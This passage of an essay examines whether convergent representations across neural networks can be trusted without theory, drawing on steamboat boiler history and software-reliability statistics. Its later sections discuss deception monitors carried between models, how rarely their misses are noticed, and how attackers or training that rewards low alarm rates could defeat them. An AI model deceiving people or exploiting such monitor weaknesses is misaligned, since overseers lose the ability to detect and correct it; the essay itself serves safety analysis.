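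Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee holds on average, so an attacker can exploit the exceptions. In the example with five readings, about 88 per cent of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 8 per cent of cases in which the readings split three to two. An attacker who could choose the readings would choose that split. The theory of linear structure has a similar weakness, because it assumes that errors are small with high probability, and an attacker would look for the improbable cases in which they are large.

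The natural latents theorem is the closest of these theories to what Einstein called a principle theory, but it has no well-tested fact to start from. Researchers have not yet established which concepts in people and networks meet its conditions.

### Does the world favour these concepts, or do the learners?

Even perfect agreement between networks would not show what caused it. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the cause is the world itself. The convergent abstraction hypothesis, illustrated earlier by the comparison of sharks and dolphins, is the weaker claim that similar learners under similar pressures are enough to produce agreement.

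On this view, some pressures are much more widespread than others. Every mind has to save memory. An exact physical description of an apple would take around 10²⁵ numbers, but describing its position and motion takes only a few, so almost any mind that deals with apples should treat them as objects. Visiting aliens would probably know arithmetic and geometry and, if they were about our size, have concepts of containers and obstacles. They would share our concepts of money and promises only if they had studied us. Networks trained on human writing are under all of these pressures.

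The difference matters most for a concept such as goodness. Some people believe that language models have learned a fairly general concept of goodness from human writing. If the structure of the world leads learners to that concept, developers could perhaps rely on it in far more capable systems. If humans and models share it only because they learn in similar ways, their versions might agree in nearly every case anyone has checked and still differ when the stakes are high. A powerful system that searches for the best action according to its own version is likely to find a case where the two differ.

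Some critics think the distinction is less sharp than this. Wings evolved several times because physical laws allow only certain ways of flying, so the pressure on the animals can't be separated from the structure of the world. That seems right about wings, but it doesn't help anyone tell in advance whether the same is true of goodness.

Others questioned whether any grouping is natural. Colours that are close when measured by red, green and blue can be far apart when measured by hue and lightness, so the groups depend on the choice of measurements. Defenders of natural abstractions reply that their definitions use only probabilities, which stay the same when someone describes the same colours with different numbers. This answers the objection for natural latents, but it doesn't establish that goodness is a natural latent.

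Critics also disagreed about morality. One argued that human moral instincts are adaptations to life as a social primate, and that intelligent insects living in colonies might not share the resulting idea of goodness. Another answered that instincts differ from concepts. People are neither completely selfish nor completely selfless, yet they understand both ideas. If this is right, a network could share the human concept of goodness without being motivated by it. That would be more useful to a developer who wants to monitor the network than to one who hopes it will behave well unsupervised.

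Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, reach a similar position from the study of perception. An animal's Umwelt is the part of the world that it can sense and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet light but not red. Bosch and colleagues propose that two systems have similar representations to the extent that they share constraints, including senses, data, goals and energy supply. They therefore expect only some systems to share some representations. They accept that a few representations may be universal, since sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle.

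Bosch and colleagues read the Platonic Representation Hypothesis as implying that whatever networks don't share is error, which should shrink as they improve. Bosch and colleagues instead expect orderly differences that reflect each system's circumstances, such as image classifiers relying on texture where people rely on shape. This is good evidence about present systems, but it can't refute a claim about where more capable ones are heading. Huh and colleagues also exempt systems built for one narrow purpose from the hypothesis. Bosch and colleagues lean towards thinking the differences would remain at any scale, since a bee with a bigger brain and more data would still not see the world as a person does.

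*Reality and Practice*, a 2026 conference paper, finds a problem in the mathematics of the original hypothesis. In the argument about contrastive learners, the networks converge on how often things occur together in their data. According to the paper, this does not require an ideal reality behind the data. Much of the networks' training data records how people use words and pictures, and those habits change, so two networks trained decades apart could represent the same word differently without either being wrong.

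Researchers could separate some of these explanations by changing one constraint at a time. One suggestion is to train a network only on another network's labels and check whether both extend those labels to new cases in the same way. If they did so despite very different designs, shared design would be a less likely cause of the agreement. The test could not rule out the influence of human data, because the first network's labels would already reflect it.

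## Can testing and safety margins stand in for a theory?

No current theory would protect someone who relies on convergence in a real network. Engineers have often built dangerous machines with theories no better than these, and many of those machines became safe. The engineers tested each machine, built it to bear more than its expected load, changed designs gradually and learned from accidents. If such methods can make up for missing knowledge, people can use convergence now and explain it later.

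High-pressure steam is a hard test of this argument. Boilers killed thousands of people before anyone properly understood why they burst. Historians have counted the explosions in enough detail to suggest why they became less common.

### Better engines, bursting boilers

James Watt's engines used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure could give more power for less money, but Watt campaigned against it because he expected explosions. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers soon built high-pressure engines, and their boilers often blew up on steamboats. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

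Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies accidents, told this history in the 1990s as a warning about software, in an essay reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). She points out that engineers quickly learned how steam acted in an engine's cylinder but knew little about the boiler, the part that exploded. They added safety valves to release steam when the pressure got too high, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated. The number of explosions kept rising, according to Leveson, because the engineers did not fully understand what went on inside a boiler and because poorly trained operators overrode the safety devices to get more work out of the engine.

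River crews knew that boilers tended to explode when the water in them was low, but they could not explain why. The main engine drove the pump that fed water to the boiler, so the pump stopped when the boat stopped at a dock. The crew kept the fire burning to save time, the water boiled away, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Most explosions therefore happened at or near docks.

Many people believed that water in a boiler could split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. Between 1831 and 1836 the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, tested this and similar ideas with money from the federal government, and blew up boilers in a quarry. Its researchers showed that the water does not split and that a boiler can explode without any sudden rise in pressure. They also showed that adding water to hot, dry steam lowers the pressure, though many people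 had thought it would burst the boiler. But few people on the rivers knew of these findings until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents distributed long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

### What made steamboats safer?

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, combined records of explosions on America's western rivers with estimates of how far people travelled. These are averages of their yearly rates:

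| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1830–39 | 27 | 292 |
| 1840–49 | 10 | 77 |
| 1850–52 | 8 | 119 |
| 1853–60 | 2 | 28 |

Steamboat boiler explosions had become about 80 per cent rarer before Congress passed an effective law. Langlois and colleagues attribute this partly to many small improvements by craftsmen, such as better iron and gauges. Shortly before 1852, many boats also got a separate pump that kept feeding the boiler at the dock. Deaths fell less steadily because a single explosion could kill more than a hundred people.

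The first federal law, in 1838, had no measurable effect. It required inspections but did not say what inspectors should check, and the boat owners paid the inspectors. The law of 1852 required a yearly test in which inspectors filled each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. It also limited the working pressure to 110 psi, required a safety valve in a locked case and let inspectors license engineers. Langlois and colleagues estimate that if the earlier trend had continued, there would have been about 6 explosions per billion person-miles from 1853 to 1860. The actual rate was about 2.

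Engineers can pressure-test a boiler without a theory of explosions. The test can reveal weakness caused by thin plates, bad rivets or rust. A boiler that holds water at 165 psi will probably hold steam at 110 psi. Testing with water is safer than testing with steam because water hardly expands if the boiler gives way.

Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have done more for safety than the law, but their data give this little support. They found a significant break in the trend at 1852 but not at 1850, just after the Commissioner's report, although knowledge may have spread too gradually to show up as a break. Leveson's view that safe high-pressure engines needed a deeper scientific foundation seems too strong for steamboats. She says nobody understood how boilers generate steam until well after 1850, but by the late 1850s the number of explosions per mile had already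 fallen about 95 per cent from the late 1820s.

Factories and railways had no similar law, and their boilers kept exploding. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, reports that typical pressures rose from 30 psi in 1850 to 80 in 1890, and that more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s. *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, in Scientific American, cites an insurer's records of 259 deaths in 1880. In 1905, boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States but only 14 in Britain, which had about half the population and had enforced strict standards since the late nineteenth century.

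One explosion that year killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) quotes a manager of the insurance company, who blamed a defect "that was impossible to discover". If that was true, better inspection would not have helped, and only a different design or a larger safety margin could have. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, and ASME published a national code in 1915, which 49 states have since adopted in some form. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to the code "outstanding", though it is judging its own work.

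### A margin for what nobody knows

A safety margin can cover dangers that nobody has identified. The original formula in ASME's code, as given in *UFC 3-430-07*, a US military manual, sets the highest pressure at which people may run a boiler:

P = (TS × t × E)/(R × FS)

TS is the strength of the metal in psi, t is the thickness of the wall, R is the boiler's radius, E is the strength of the seams as a fraction of the plate's, and FS is the factor of safety. By this formula, a boiler with a radius of 30 inches, half-inch plates of 60,000 psi steel, and seams 80 per cent as strong as the plates should burst at 800 psi. With a safety factor of 5, people may run it at 160 psi.

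Without the safety factor (FS), the formula is already a small theory that compares the force pushing the boiler apart with the strength of the metal holding it together. The safety factor allows for what this theory leaves out, such as rust, hidden flaws and extra stress around openings.

As engineers learned to calculate stresses in detail, they needed less of a margin. ASME (1969) explained that they could now replace part of a larger factor that "really reflected lack of knowledge". MIT OpenCourseWare's *Structural Design Notes* compares parts of nuclear reactors, which have a safety factor of 3, with heating boilers, which have one of 5. The reactor parts can have the smaller factor, although a reactor accident would be far worse, because their makers must do much more analysis, testing and inspection. With a factor of 3 instead of 5, the same vessel could run at a pressure two thirds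 higher, or have walls 40 per cent thinner.

So testing and margins probably prevented most of the explosions, while better theory let engineers use less metal for the same safety. Theory also drew attention to dangers that a single pressure test can miss. For example, metal can crack after thousands of changes in load, none of which would break it alone. Engineers therefore measure how many cycles a sample survives at each level of stress. They still keep a large margin, designing for either half the stress or a twentieth of the cycles, whichever is stricter.

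### What 10,000 clean trials show

Suppose a developer moves a deception monitor from one model to another and tests it n times without a failure. The developer can work out how high the true failure rate p might still be:

1. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. Find the failure rate at which such a clean record would have a probability of only 5 per cent, so that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
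3. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor fails less than 0.03 per cent of the time. If it checks a million conversations a day, it could still fail nearly 300 times a day. One failure in the 10,000 trials would raise the upper limit to about 0.047 per cent.

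Testing can show how often a monitor fails only if the trials are independent and the developer draws them in the same way as the inputs the monitor will meet in use. Suppose the model tries to deceive someone in one conversation out of 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 conversations has a 37 per cent chance of containing no deception. To show that the monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent of deceptions, the developer needs it to catch about 300 in a row, which would take about 3 million ordinary conversations to collect. Staging 300 deceptions would take much less work, but real ones may look different. The calculation does not cover attackers, because they don't choose their inputs at random.

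Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed how quickly testing becomes impractical when failures must be very rare. Regulators often want a critical aircraft system to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is a reasonable demand, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. But if people know nothing else about a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

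t₀/(t₀ + t)

After t₀ hours of testing without failure, the probability that the system will run for another t hours without failure is one half when t equals t₀. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, testers would first have to run the system for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

Fixing faults as they appear does not solve this problem. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only more testing can rule that out.

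A good record on earlier projects helps less than one might expect. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and all success rates were considered equally likely beforehand, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful transfers of a monitor between models, the next transfer would still have a one in twelve chance of failing. Even this estimate assumes that the next pair of models resembles the first ten pairs.

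### Does a network have a working pressure?

Boiler inspectors did not need a billion hours of testing, because surviving a high pressure is good evidence that a boiler will survive a lower one. Littlewood and Strigini explain that such arguments require an identifiable stress, such as pressure, and a system that responds to it continuously. Software usually has neither, and it fails on particular combinations of events. For example, a program that handles a million records may crash on ten if one of them contains an unexpected character.

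Neural networks are partly like boilers and partly like software. Wu and Khosla found that agreement between language models fell gradually as they moved from ordinary sentences to invented words, so unfamiliarity behaves somewhat like a stress. A developer could test a monitor on text much stranger than it is likely to see, and treat the difference as a safety margin. But a barely visible change to a photograph can make an image classifier give a completely different answer. No one has found a measure of stress for which passing a harsh test implies safety against every milder attack.

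Engineers also use redundancy as a safety margin. Some aircraft makers have had several teams write the same program separately and used the answer that most versions gave. This would work very well if the versions failed independently, but in experiments they failed together more often than independent versions would. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. Language models also share mistakes, so using several as monitors adds less protection than their number suggests.

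Leveson recommends simple designs and separate safeguards instead. One Canadian nuclear plant had a shutdown program of only about 6,000 lines, which engineers could check in detail, along with hardware devices in case it failed. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, removed the usual hardware safety devices because they trusted the software, and the machine gave several patients massive overdoses. By the same reasoning, a monitor carried over from another model would be a reasonable addition to a developer's other safeguards but a poor replacement for them.

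### Four uses of convergence

The results so far differ a great deal between uses, and so do the consequences of a failure.

**Joining parts of two models.** Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested this with world models, which are networks that predict what will happen after an action. A planner can use one to try out actions before taking them. Li and colleagues built theirs on different vision networks, including DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE. They then joined the first three layers of one model's predictor to the last three of another's, and trained only small adapters to connect them. These are the percentages of successful plans in two simulated navigation tasks:

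| First half | Second half | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90 | 62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76 | 64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84 | 42 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74 | 2 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88 | 50 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72 | 0 |

On their own, the DINOv2 and SigLIP models both succeeded every time in PointMaze. In Wall, DINOv2 succeeded 90 per cent of the time and SigLIP 86 per cent. The MAE model succeeded 88 per cent of the time in PointMaze and 56 per cent in Wall. The joined models often kept much of this ability, which shows that their two halves had something useful in common. But they failed almost completely in Wall when the first half came from the MAE model.

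Li and colleagues attribute this to the MAE model's weakness in Wall, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same model's second half worked fairly well with another model's first half. Their similarity measurements did not clearly predict the failure either, since the three models had visibly similar internal geometry in Wall. But anyone who ran the joined model would see at once that it did not work.

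They also divide a joined model's success rate by the product of the two original rates to measure how much ability it keeps. This ratio makes weak pairs look better than they are. In Wall, DINOv2 joined to MAE scores 0.42/(0.90 × 0.56) = 0.83, although it succeeds less than half as often as DINOv2 alone.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, usually so that a computer can search for similar texts. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a program to translate one model's embeddings into another's without showing it the same text embedded by both models. In the best cases, the cosine similarity between the translated and true embeddings was 0.92, where 1 means the two point in exactly the same direction.

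They presented this partly as a security risk, because someone who steals a database of embeddings could translate them into a familiar model's format and infer private facts about the original texts. A thief can benefit even if the translation works only some of the time, but a defender needs a monitor that works nearly every time, so unexplained convergence may be more useful to attackers than to defenders for now.

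Gorbett and Jana moved classifiers from one model to another. The classifiers, which are probes like those in many proposed monitors, still did better than guessing, but some lost much of their accuracy.

A steering direction is a list of numbers added to a model's internal numbers to change its behaviour, for example to make it refuse harmful requests. Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could move such directions between language models with a learned map. A developer can easily see whether the second model now refuses a test request, but may not notice if the direction also changes the model's behaviour elsewhere. When a probe misses a deception, the failure is even harder to notice, because the result looks the same as it would for an honest conversation.

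Some researchers hope to have a powerful system pursue its own concept of what people value. No experiment has shown that this is safe. Testing the system on 10,000 ordinary moral questions would hardly help, because a concept that matches ours in ordinary cases may still fail once the system optimises for it.

From safest to riskiest, the uses compare as follows:

| Use | Would people notice a failure? | Could they undo it? | What might search for errors? |
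|---|---|---|---|
| Joining world models in a simulation | Yes, the plan fails | Yes | A planner looking for good actions |
| Translating embeddings for a search engine | Usually, if they check a sample | Yes | People who want their pages to rank higher |
| Carrying over a steering direction | Partly | Usually, by removing it | Users trying to get around refusals |
| Carrying over a deception probe | Rarely | Only before harm is done | Attackers, or training that rewards a low alarm rate |
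| Trusting a concept of a good outcome | Perhaps not in time | Perhaps not | The system itself |

The order depends on the circumstances as well as the technique. A joined world model that controlled a robot near people would be much riskier than one in a simulated maze. Developers can make a probe safer by never training the model on the probe's output and by keeping other ways to catch deception.

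### The case for opening the box

Wentworth, the researcher behind the natural abstraction hypothesis, argues for what he calls gears-level models, which describe a system's internal parts and how they affect one another, while black-box models only relate inputs to outputs. He compares gears-level models to capital investments because they take more work at first but remain useful when conditions change.

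Suppose a closed box has a crank on one side and a pointer on the other. One person turns the crank 10,000 times and finds that the pointer always makes three turns for each turn of the crank. Another person opens the box and sees a wheel with 30 teeth driving a wheel with 10. If a mechanic replaces the smaller wheel with one that has 15 teeth, the second person knows immediately that the pointer will now make two turns. The first person's 10,000 trials are now misleading, and no one could have predicted the change from them.

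Developers change their networks' designs and training all the time, so they often don't know whether earlier test results still apply. Repeating the tests after every change is expensive and still misses rare failures.

The reply is that theories can also fail without warning. The person who opened the box assumed that the teeth never slip. If a worn tooth slips under a heavy load, the theory will still predict exactly two turns, but someone who had tested the box under heavy loads would know that the prediction is wrong. In the 1850s, the US Treasury introduced a boiler safety device called the Evans safety guard. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) presents it as a failure of scientific technology.

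Littlewood and Strigini similarly point out that a mathematical proof of a program's correctness applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Engineers in other fields add a margin to cover such errors, which is why even a carefully analysed reactor vessel has a safety factor of 3 and not 1. But a margin requires a measure of stress, which software usually lacks.

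Someone who prefers gears-level models can answer that the assumptions in these models are at least easier to list. A person who knows about the gear teeth can inspect them for wear, which someone who has seen only the closed box wouldn't know to do. A theory of convergence would still need testing, but developers could use it to decide what to vary in the tests, as boiler inspectors knew to raise the pressure.
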